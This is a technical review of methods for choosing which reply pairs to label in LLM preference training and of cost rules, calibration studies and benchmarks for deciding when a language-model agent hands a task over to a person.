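ADPO would request a label for A, which has the smallest estimated difference, although the label could hardly matter. A rule that selects the widest range would choose C, even though every value in that range, from 0.6 to 2.4, favours the same reply. The greedy rule described earlier, from *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, chooses B. That rule scores each comparison by the half-width of its range minus the size of its estimated difference, as shown in the last column.

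This rule can still waste labels on ties. The range for an exact tie always includes zero, so the tie's score never becomes negative, and once the other pairs are settled, the tie gets all the remaining labels. The theory assumes no exact ties, so in practice this rule also needs a tolerance at which it stops requesting labels.

### Designing the set of comparisons

Optimal experimental design is the branch of statistics for choosing measurements in advance. The designer decides what share of the budget each possible pair should get so that the answers leave as little uncertainty as possible. A D-optimal design minimizes the volume of the confidence ellipsoid, and a G-optimal design minimizes the largest uncertainty about any one prediction. Neither criterion depends on how the developer will use the estimates.

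Han, Goyal and Ma (2026), in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, choose pairs according to their value for the final policy. They prove that after n labels the policy falls short of the best one by an amount on the order of

tr( I Σ⁻¹ ) / n

where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Σ is now an average over the selected pairs, so it shows how well they cover each direction. I, here the Fisher information matrix, shows how much an error in each direction would change the policy. The shortfall measures reward minus a penalty for moving away from the original model.

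Suppose replies have two features, accuracy and friendliness. Some pairs differ by 1 in accuracy and others by 1 in friendliness, and no pair differs in both. If accuracy pairs get a share p of the labels, the criterion becomes

a/p + b/(1 − p)

where a and b are the diagonal entries of I. For a linear model, they are the variances of the two features among the replies that the policy would give. Suppose the standard deviation is 3 for accuracy and 1 for friendliness, so a = 9 and b = 1.

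| Share for accuracy pairs | Accuracy term | Friendliness term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 450 | 1 | 451 |
| 50% | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| 75% | 12 | 4 | 16 |
| 90% | 10 | 10 | 20 |

The best split is proportional to the standard deviations, 3 to 1, so 75% of the labels go to accuracy. An even split needs 25% more labels for the same bound, and with two features it never needs more than twice as many. The savings are much larger if the pool is badly unbalanced. If only 2% of its pairs differ in accuracy, random selection needs about 28 times as many labels as the best design. When the pool already covers the important differences well, the best design improves little on random selection.

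The proof first shows that, near the best policy, the loss from a small error in the weights is roughly quadratic, and that I determines how much each direction counts. After n labels, the squared errors are proportional to Σ⁻¹/n, and combining this with the quadratic loss gives the trace. A statistical inequality then shows that no other way of estimating the policy from the same comparisons can improve on this by more than a constant factor.

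The ideal design depends on the best policy, which nobody knows before collecting labels. Han and colleagues therefore calculate a design from the starting model, because the training objective keeps the final policy close to that model. Their guarantee weakens as the distance between the two grows. In simulations that matched the theory, their design did almost as well as the ideal one. Uniform random sampling needed more labels, especially when the budget was small. Choosing replies in proportion to their probability under the starting model did worst, so comparing a model's most probable replies can be a poor use of the budget.

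They also tested the design on real language models. One experiment used GPT-2-large on film reviews and measured reward with a sentiment classifier. With 175 labels for a pool of 1,000 prompts, the designed selection gave a better balance between reward and distance from the original model than the first 175 comparisons. In another, they trained Pythia-2.8B on 50% or 60% of the 160,800 pairs from Anthropic's dataset of human preferences. GPT-4.1, acting as judge, chose replies from the model trained on designed selections more often than replies from a model trained on the same number of arbitrary pairs. The first or arbitrary pairs in a file are not necessarily a random sample, so these experiments are weaker evidence than the simulations that designed selection beats random selection.

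*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* would allocate the same budget differently. It divides the uncertainty about each pair by the size of the true difference in reward, then allocates labels to minimize the largest of these ratios. Suppose the accuracy pairs differ in reward by 1 and the friendliness pairs by 0.1, and the two features now vary equally among the policy's replies. Han and colleagues' criterion then splits the labels evenly. If we ignore the slope of the link function, the ratio criterion gives 99% of them to friendliness, because small differences take many more answers to detect.

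This makes sense if the developer wants a reward model that orders every pair correctly. But it can be wasteful for the final policy, since choosing the wrong reply in a near tie loses only 0.1. The paper leaves open how the accuracy of a reward model affects the language model trained with it.

Another drawback of its design algorithm is that it collects labels for the same comparisons twice. The first round, done in stages, determines which comparisons it needs. The second is necessary because the confidence bound for the final estimate is valid only if earlier labels did not influence the selection. The greedy rule avoids this repetition, but the paper proves a label count for that rule only in one simple case.

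### Large gaps and small gaps

Melikidze and colleagues compared nine ways of choosing pairs of replies, including random selection. Thirty language models, ranging from 0.5 to 671 billion parameters, each replied to about 60,000 prompts from UltraFeedback. For the methods that need predictions, an ensemble of small networks estimated each reply's reward and the uncertainty about it. Each method chose one pair per prompt, and another language model, Qwen 3 235B, acted as judge where a method needed one. Melikidze and colleagues then used each set of pairs to train a language model with 8 billion parameters by DPO and, separately, a reward model.

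The scores are gains over the starting model on a scale from 0 to 1. The language-model score averages four tests of mathematics, instruction following, truthfulness and chat quality.

| Method | Pair chosen | Replies judged per prompt | Language model | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Any two replies | 2 | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| UltraFeedback | Best of four random replies and one of the others | 4 | +0.036 | +0.287 |
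| InfoMax | Most uncertain preference | 2 | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| DTS | Two replies that may be the best | 2 | +0.023 | +0.224 |
| MaxMinLCB | A strong reply and its toughest rival | 2 | +0.016 | +0.230 |
| DRTS | A likely best and a likely worst reply | 2 | +0.127 | +0.312 |
| DeltaUCB | Largest plausible difference | 2 | +0.120 | +0.339 |
| MaxMin | Best and worst according to the judge | 30 | +0.111 | +0.318 |
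| DeltaQwen | Always the same large and small model | 0 | +0.137 | +0.100 |

For the language model, InfoMax, DTS and MaxMinLCB scored 0.023 to 0.030 lower than random selection. Melikidze and colleagues treat differences of at least 0.008 as meaningful. These three methods come from research on comparisons in bandit problems, where the aim is to find the best reply or reduce uncertainty. DTS found good replies but paired them with each other, so its preferred replies scored only 0.27 more than the rejected ones on the judge's five-point scale, compared with 0.96 for random selection and 2.78 for DRTS. InfoMax often chose replies from small, older models, whose quality was hardest to predict.

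DRTS and DeltaUCB did much better with large gaps. A model trained on 5,000 to 10,000 of their pairs outperformed one trained on 60,000 random pairs. This is compatible with labels being most informative near a tie, because a pair can be useful for training even when its label adds little information. For example, when a model with 32 billion parameters and one with 0.6 billion answer the same prompt, the developer can usually guess which reply is better, but the contrast between the replies still helps training. DeltaQwen assumed that the larger model's reply was better and got the highest language-model score without any labels.

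The results for DRTS and DeltaUCB are therefore stronger evidence about which pairs to train on than about which labels to buy. A developer might train on obvious pairs with assumed labels and pay reviewers only for doubtful ones. ADPO tries to do something close to this. DeltaQwen also has weaknesses. It was the worst method for the reward model, and its results dropped sharply when Melikidze and colleagues replaced DPO with two related training methods, IPO and SimPO.

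The pool also has to contain large gaps. DRTS did much worse when only the 15 largest models supplied replies, but it did about as well with the five largest and five smallest as with all 30. A developer who has only drafts from one good model may find few gaps this large.

### Choosing prompts by preference variance

A method can also select prompts. Guo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization*, generate five replies to each prompt and score them with a reward model. They use the scores to calculate the probability that each reply would beat each of the others. The preference variance is the variance of these probabilities. It is zero if all the replies have the same score, and it cannot exceed 0.25. For example, if two of four replies score 0 and two score 2, a reply from the better pair has an 88% probability of beating one from the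 worse pair, and the variance is about 0.10.

They prove that the size of a DPO update from one prompt is at most proportional to the cube root of this variance. If one prompt has an eighth of another's variance, its bound is half as large, other things being equal. Prompts with very low variance can therefore change the model only slightly. High variance allows a large update but does not guarantee a useful one, because the variance could come from erratic reward-model scores.

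The main test compared models trained on the half of the prompts with the highest variance, a random half, and the half with the lowest variance. The table shows how often a language-model judge preferred each model's replies to reference replies in AlpacaEval 2.0, adjusted for length.

| Starting model and prompts | Highest half | Random half | Lowest half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, UltraFeedback | 36.2% | 34.9% | 34.8% |
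| Llama 3.1 8B, Chatbot Arena | 36.2% | 33.6% | 32.9% |
| Mistral 7B, UltraFeedback | 31.2% | 31.0% | 30.1% |
| Mistral 7B, Chatbot Arena | 32.5% | 29.1% | 28.2% |

The highest half always came first, but for Mistral on UltraFeedback it led the random half by only 0.2 points, and the two were equal without the length adjustment. On a second benchmark, Arena-Hard, the lowest half beat the random half in two of the four settings, by 0.4 and 1.1 points. Since the theory predicts the opposite, differences of about a point may be noise. The leads of 2.6 and 3.4 points on Chatbot Arena are more convincing. A reward model supplied all the preferences in this test.

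Guo and colleagues also trained Llama on only the tenth of UltraFeedback prompts with the highest preference variance, using the dataset's original labels. The model scored 34.3% on AlpacaEval, compared with 32.5% when trained on the full dataset. They call these labels human, though a language model produced them. They report no result for a random tenth of the prompts. In Ji and colleagues' experiment, ordinary DPO performed almost as well when it stopped after 58% of the labels, so a smaller dataset can do well without careful selection. Guo and colleagues' result shows that a tenth of the data can be enough for this model, but not that preference variance is the best way to choose it.

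### When random selection does as well

In their tests on reward models, Melikidze and colleagues found that random selection clearly beat DTS, MaxMinLCB and DeltaQwen and scored within 0.02 of InfoMax, a difference they consider too small to be meaningful.

The apparent lead of DRTS and DeltaUCB on reward models also shrank in repeated runs. Over five seeds, the average gain was 0.277 for DRTS and 0.282 for DeltaUCB, almost the same as the 0.278 reported for random selection. The five-seed check did not include random selection, so the comparison is rough. For language models, the two methods averaged gains of 0.114 and 0.101 over five seeds, lower than in the main table but still more than twice the gain from random selection.

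Melikidze and colleagues think reward models benefit more from variety than from large gaps. Random selection draws almost equally on all 30 models and so covers good, mediocre and poor replies. It also did well for language models trained with IPO or SimPO, but only with a large dataset.

Random selection can be competitive because it doesn't depend on an uncertainty score that may be wrong, and because an early mistake by the model cannot affect which pairs the reviewers see later. In the example with accuracy and friendliness, it does badly only if the differences that matter are rare in the pool. A developer can estimate how rare they are by first labelling a small random sample, which also provides a baseline for judging more complex methods.

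### What a fair comparison needs

A fair test must give every method the same number of labels, including those used to set up the method. ADPO with Γ = 1.5 requested 32,000 labels, but a developer who tried all four thresholds would need at least 43,000. The ensemble in ActiveUltraFeedback and the calculation of preference variance both start from existing reward models trained on other preference data. If a developer has no suitable reward model for a specialized subject, the count should include the labels needed to train one.

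A fair comparison also requires equal computation. ActiveUltraFeedback generates 30 replies per prompt, while random selection needs only two. If generating and scoring the other 28 costs as much as one label, random selection should get twice as many labels for the same money. The comparison should also account for tuning, because Melikidze and colleagues searched for the best settings for each method that used the ensemble, and random selection had no such settings to adjust.

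Repeated runs show how large a difference must be to exceed chance variation. Over five seeds, the standard deviation for DRTS was 0.006 for the language model and 0.025 for the reward model. If another method varies equally, a difference between single runs is reliable only above about 0.017 for the language model and 0.07 for the reward model. With five runs of each method, these thresholds fall to roughly 0.008 and 0.03. In the main table, DRTS leads random selection by 0.081 for the language model, far more than chance would explain, but by only 0.034 for the reward model.

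Testing whether a method saves people's time requires labels from people. On one set of comparisons, the judge in ActiveUltraFeedback agreed with human annotators only 62.7% of the time, where guessing would give about 50%. A rule that selects questions that are easy for this judge may not select questions that are easy for human reviewers. The table shows who supplied the labels and who assessed the results in the main language-model experiments.

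| Experiment | Source of labels | Comparison with a similar number of labels | Assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADPO | Language model | DPO stopped early | Tests with known answers |
| ActiveUltraFeedback | Language model | Random pairs | Three automatic tests, one with a language-model judge |
| Preference variance, halves | Reward model | Random half | Language-model judges |
| Preference variance, top tenth | Language model | None | Language-model judges |
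| Han and colleagues, Anthropic data | People | Arbitrary pairs | GPT-4.1 |

Only the last experiment used human labels, and even there a language model assessed the results. In a test with real reviewers, the developer should record how long they take to label each pair. Reviewers may need several minutes to compare two nearly equal replies but only seconds when one is clearly better, so a method that requests half as many labels could take just as much of their time.

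## Setting the point at which a language-model agent hands over

Labels collected for training change the model, but once people are using an agent, the answer to a question usually settles only the request at hand. If the agent asks whether it may delete a folder and a person says no, the model stays the same. The agent will be just as uncertain about the next similar request unless the developer stores the answer and trains on it later. The earlier query bounds relied on the learner improving with each answer, so they do not apply here, and the number of handovers can grow in proportion to the number of requests. Unlike a query during learning, each handover has to be justified by its benefit to the present request alone.

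### The cost rule

Suppose a wrong answer costs 50 and a question costs 2, in the same unit, and the person who answers is always right. If the agent's chance of error is e, acting alone costs 50e on average and asking costs 2. The agent should therefore hand over when e is above 4%. In general, with L now the cost of an error and c the cost of asking, it should hand over when

e > c/L

*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) proves that this threshold minimizes the expected cost if the agent's estimates of e are correct.

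Now suppose the agent reports a 2% chance of error when the true rate is 10%. It doesn't ask, because it estimates that acting will cost 1 on average. Acting actually costs 5 on average, which is 3 more than asking. Over 1,000 such requests, the agent makes about 100 errors, which cost 5,000, while 1,000 questions would have cost 2,000. An agent that makes the opposite mistake, reporting 10% when the true rate is 2%, loses only 1 per request on average, because it asks at a cost of 2 when acting would have cost 1. With these costs, a needless handover wastes at most 2, but a missed one can waste up to 48.

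A constant bias in an agent's estimates of its chance of error has the same effect as moving the threshold. If the agent understates every chance by 8 percentage points and its threshold is 4%, it hands over only when the true chance exceeds 12%.

The cost of an error also depends on the action. If wrongly deleting the only copy of a client's records costs 5,000, the threshold is 0.04%. Random checks can hardly confirm an error rate that low, so it is simpler for the agent to ask before every such deletion.

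### When the helper can be wrong

Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, drops the assumption of a perfect helper. If the helper is right with probability q, handing over costs c + (1 − q)L on average, and the agent should do it when

e > (1 − q) + c/L

| Helper's accuracy, q | Hand over when the chance of error exceeds |
|---|---|
| 100% | 4% |
| 98% | 6% |
| 90% | 14% |
| 70% | 34% |

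An agent that has a 10% chance of being wrong should consult a reviewer who is right 98% of the time, but not one who is right 90% of the time.

To set the handover point, a designer needs to know the helper's accuracy on the requests it would receive, which tend to be the hard ones. In Shaikh's test, described below, the helper solved 80.9% of all tasks but only 54 of the 97 that the first model had failed. A designer who used the overall figure would expect too much from each handover.

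A reviewer may also see the agent's proposed answer and its confidence. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026) studies yes-or-no decisions of this kind. It cites earlier results showing that a rational person who trusts a model more when its confidence is higher may never reach the best decisions, even if that confidence is well calibrated. This problem disappears if the chance that "yes" is correct never falls when either the person's or the model's confidence in "yes" rises. The best rule is then a threshold on the model's confidence that depends on the person's own confidence. The designer should therefore measure q with reviewers who see exactly what the agent will send them.

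### How well agents predict their own failures

The cost rule needs an estimate of e, and the simplest way to get one is to ask the model. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, did this for 100 difficult programming tasks. At several points, a second copy of the model that did the work estimated the chance of success.

| Model | Actual success | Estimate a quarter of the way through | Estimate three quarters of the way through | Estimate after finishing |
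|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 67% | 47% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 87% | 67% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 58% | 17% | 61% |

If an error were three times as bad as a question, the agent should hand over when its chance of error exceeds 33%. GPT-5.2-Codex's average final estimate implies a 27% chance of error, so at that estimate it would act alone, but its true error rate was 65%. The estimates of success fell as the work progressed, but by about as much in successful runs as in failed ones, so the drop did not show which tasks to hand over.

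Asking the second copy to look for bugs before giving its estimate reduced the expected calibration error from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT-5.2-Codex and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude Opus 4.5, but roughly doubled the price of each check. This error is the average gap between predicted and actual success among cases with similar predictions. For GPT-5.2-Codex, the prompt only lowered all the estimates by about the same amount. Recalibrating the original estimates against known outcomes reduced the error to 0.01, but recalibration cannot make a model better at telling its successes from its failures.

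A small calibration error is therefore not enough. Suppose half of the assistant's requests have a 1% chance of error and half have a 19% chance, and the agent reports 10% for all of them. Its calibration error is zero, but with a threshold of 4% it hands over every request, at a cost of 2 each. An agent that could separate the two groups would hand over only the second, for an average cost of 1.25 per request. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the predicted probability of success and the outcome (1 or 0), so lower is better. It is 0.090 for the first agent and 0.082 for the second. Shaikh recommends it as the main measure because it detects this weakness.

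Overconfidence appears in other kinds of work too. In *Blind Spots* (2026), models estimated their chances on command-line tasks before starting, and overestimated them by 13 percentage points in the best case and 41 in the worst. In the long web searches in *Last Step Matters* (2026), one model's confidence averaged 77% halfway through, but it succeeded only 31% of the time. By the end its confidence had fallen to 65%, still about twice its success rate.

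An agent can also report high confidence at every step of a task that is heading for failure, because each step looks reasonable on its own. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) defines confidence at each step as the probability that the whole task will succeed, given everything so far. The cost rule requires this probability whenever L is the cost of a failed task. In *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026) estimate the probability of success from features of the entire run and report better calibration than existing methods on eight benchmarks. Because their estimate uses the entire run, it is better suited to a check before delivery than to a decision to stop halfway.

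### What models do when they know the costs

A good estimate of e helps only if the agent compares it with the right threshold. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested this comparison with eight models from four families. The models predicted whether a hotel guest would cancel, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether readers would call a comment toxic, and which of two films a user would prefer. The correct answers came from records of real human decisions. After each prediction, the model chose whether to act on it or hand the case to a person. A fifth task, on moral dilemmas, was a side check.

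In the main condition, the prompt stated how accurate a simple statistical rule was in cases of that kind. All the models handed over less often as this accuracy rose. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju fitted a line to each model's choices to find its threshold, the accuracy at which it would hand over half the time. The thresholds differed greatly, at 53% for GPT-5-mini, 91% for GPT-5-nano, 56% for Qwen3.5-9B and 81% for the much larger Qwen3.5-397B. For two models the threshold was above 100%, so even perfect accuracy would not have brought their fitted handover rate below half. Since the prompt gave no costs, none of these thresholds is wrong in itself. But GPT-5-mini behaved as if an error cost about twice as much as a question, and GPT-5-nano as if it cost 11 times as much. In the example with costs of 50 and 2, the ratio is 25.

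DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju inferred the models' confidence from how often they handed over. They removed the accuracy figure from the prompt and found which stated accuracy would have produced the same handover rate. By this measure, the models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition. GPT-5-mini's inferred accuracy averaged 80%, close to its actual 78%, but it underestimated its accuracy by up to 38 percentage points on loans and overestimated it by up to 27 on toxic comments.

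They then told two of the models that a wrong answer cost four times as much as a handover, so the threshold for handing over was 75% accuracy. The table shows how often each model made the choice with the lower expected cost.

| Condition | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| No costs stated | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning before answering | 61.9% | 73.2% |
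| Costs stated and more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Finally, they trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked examples showing how to take the accuracy from the prompt, multiply the error rate by the cost ratio and compare the result with the cost of asking. The model then chose correctly in almost every case, including on the film task, which was not in its training data. It had learned the cost rule but not how to estimate its own accuracy. When they removed the accuracy figure, its score on two of the tasks fell to about 84%. The model invented a figure, usually between 75% and 85%, and did the arithmetic correctly with it. At a cost ratio of 50, any figure in that range leads to a handover, so inventing one did not affect the choice. At a ratio of 4, only 48% to 68% of its choices were correct.

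*Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (You, Jia and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in which a correct answer earned 1 point, a wrong one earned 0, and consulting an expert deducted up to 1.5 points. At the largest deduction, even a correct expert answer scored −0.5, so a model should never have asked, however unsure it was of its own answer. Seven models with their reasoning mode switched off still asked in 20.8% to 94.1% of cases. When advice was free, raising the expert's stated accuracy from 60% to 95% should have increased the rate of asking by 42 to 72 percentage points, but the actual changes ranged from −4 to +6.

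Giving the models the expected score of each choice improved their decisions in a test that used only numbers. In real question answering, a similar table of scores made the models' own answers less accurate, by 6 to 36 percentage points in one setting. Training reduced the points lost through bad choices by 59% to 87%, but it also made the models less consistent across situations where asking had the same expected score.

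You et al. got better results when a separate program, rather than the model, decided when to hand over. Eight models answered 2,000 trivia questions, with a larger model as the expert. The program applied the cost rule and earned 0.18 to 0.27 points more per question than the models' own choices. Using one average accuracy per model worked as well as using a separate confidence for each question, so the gain came from comparing the costs correctly rather than from knowing which questions were hard. A designer can do the same by having the model report its confidence and ordinary code compare it with c/L.

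### Handing over before the answer is finished

An agent that finishes every answer before deciding whether to hand over wastes its work on the ones it hands over. Shaikh's method can stop earlier. A language model writes its answer in short pieces called tokens, and for each one it calculates the probabilities of the possible tokens. The method records three signals: how spread out these probabilities are, the probability of the token chosen, and the margin between the two most likely tokens. Shaikh ran the model on tasks with known outcomes and fitted a logistic regression, which converts the running averages of the signals into a probability that the finished answer will be correct. The regression is needed because a model can write wrong code fluently, so none of the signals can be treated as the chance of success. The agent updates the regression's estimate as it writes and hands over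 the first time the estimate falls below a threshold.

Choosing the threshold is harder than at the end of an answer, because the agent can also wait. If it compares only handing over now with finishing alone, the threshold for the probability of success is

q − c/L + (remaining tokens × cost per token)/L

In a simulation with 40 tokens, q = 0.9, L = 1, c = 0.15 and a cost of 0.002 per token, this threshold starts at 0.83. The agent's average success rate was only 0.60, so it handed over 62% of requests after one token. But waiting for another token adds only 0.002 to the total and may resolve the agent's uncertainty. If we work backwards from the last token to include the value of waiting, the threshold stays between 0.02 and 0.08 until the final step, when it jumps to 0.75. With these thresholds, the agent answered 96.0% of requests correctly and handed over 40%, compared with 93.4% and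 68% under the simpler rule.

The test on real models used a fixed threshold instead of this schedule. A model with 1.5 billion parameters worked on 257 short programming tasks and could hand them to a stronger model with 7 billion parameters, rather than to a person.

| Method | Tasks solved | Tokens, relative to the small model alone |
|---|---|---|
| Small model alone | 62.3% | 1.00 |
| Hand over after a finished answer | 75.0% | 1.41 |
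| Hand over while writing | 74.7% | 0.98 |
| Large model alone | 80.9% | – |

The early handovers came, on average, 29% of the way through an answer. The token count understates the compute they use, because it weights tokens from the larger and smaller models equally. If the agent handed over to a human reviewer instead, the saved tokens would matter little compared with the reviewer's time.

Early handovers also rest on weaker evidence. The estimate ranked a random success above a random failure 51% of the time at the start of an answer, hardly better than chance, and 76% of the time by the end. The main weakness is still answers that are confidently wrong. When Shaikh made 30% of the failures in the simulation produce the same signals as successes, accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%. The agent also handed over fewer requests, 37% instead of 47%, even though it needed more help.

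### Questions that agents never ask

In these experiments the agent is always given the choice, whereas in ordinary work it first has to notice that something is missing. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) added three to five gaps, such as a missing value or two contradictory instructions, to each of 300 programming and database tasks. Most gaps become apparent only while the agent is working. The agent can ask a language model playing a person, which supplies the missing fact if the question is about one of the gaps. Since the gaps are known, the benchmark can count the needed questions that an agent never asked. The table shows the results for database tasks, where "solved" means solved at least once in three attempts.

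| Model | Solved with all facts given | Solved when it had to ask | Gaps it asked about | Questions about a real gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% |

On programming tasks, the models asked too little. None asked about more than 37% of the gaps or solved more than 10% of the tasks. The models in You and colleagues' test instead asked too much, probably because every question listed the expert as an option, so the models did not have to discover a need for help.

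Training can improve this skill. Trinh and colleagues rewarded a 32-billion-parameter model with 0.3 for each question about a real gap, deducted 0.1 for any other question, and added a final bonus for the share of gaps found. Leaving the bonus aside, asking raises the expected reward if the question has more than a one in four chance of being about a real gap. The trained model asked about more gaps and wasted fewer questions, and training on database tasks also helped with programming. Newer models also do better. Scale Labs' leaderboard for the benchmark lists Muse Wonder 1.0 at 79.67, Muse Spark 1.3 at 66.89 and GPT-6 Astra at 65.32.

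Developers can also look at real use. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on 500,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's programming agent. On the most complex tasks, the agent stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest tasks, and more often than users interrupted it. Users with about 10 sessions interrupted the agent in 5% of turns, and experienced users did so in about 9%. Experienced users also let the agent run without approving each action in over 40% of sessions, compared with roughly 20% for new users.

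| Why the agent stopped | Share | Why users interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | To supply missing context or corrections | 32% |
| To gather diagnostics or test results | 21% | The agent was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To request credentials or access | 12% | To take the next step themselves | 7% |
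| To get approval for an action | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Claude itself sorted the sessions into these categories. Anthropic cautions that the agent may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions.

Such logs record the agent's questions, so they can show whether it asks more often on harder tasks. The number of necessary questions it failed to ask is harder to find, because the logs don't distinguish a wrong guess that nobody noticed from a correct one. Interruptions to supply missing context give a partial indication, since some of them probably replaced a question the agent should have asked. But users who aren't watching don't interrupt, so a fall in interruptions can mean that the agent has improved or that people have stopped checking.

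### Checking the handover point

Suppose the assistant reports a 3% chance of error on each of 100,000 requests and so acts alone on all of them. Its true error rate is 2% on 90,000 billing requests and 12% on 10,000 tax requests. This averages to exactly 3%, so a single calibration check across all requests would not reveal the problem. If an error costs 50 and a handover costs 2, acting alone on the tax requests costs 60,000, while handing them all to a reliable reviewer would cost 20,000.

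A designer can check for such problems in four steps:

1. **Calibration by task type.** The designer compares the agent's logged estimates with checked outcomes separately for each type of task. About 400 random checks per type measure an error rate of 4% to within roughly 2 percentage points.
2. **Missed handovers.** A reviewer checks a random sample of the requests that the agent kept, as in the random audits of other triggers. One mistake does not prove that the agent should have asked, because the rule accepts up to four errors in 100. The agent is missing handovers if the error rate for a whole group is above the threshold, as it is for the tax requests.
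3. **Needless handovers.** The designer compares the agent's logged answers with the reviewers' answers. At a 10% chance of error, nine in ten handovers will confirm what the agent proposed, and they are still worth their cost. Handovers are needless if the error rate for the group is below the threshold. For part of the sample, reviewers should answer before they see the agent's proposal, since they might otherwise simply agree with it.
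4. **Reviewer load.** The designer records how long each handover takes, including the interruption, and has a second reviewer check some of the answers. These figures update c and q. If a question really costs 4 and reviewers are right 95% of the time, the threshold rises from 4% to 13%, and the assistant should keep the tax requests after all.

The designer should repeat these checks whenever the model changes, because even two models from the same family can hand over at very different points.
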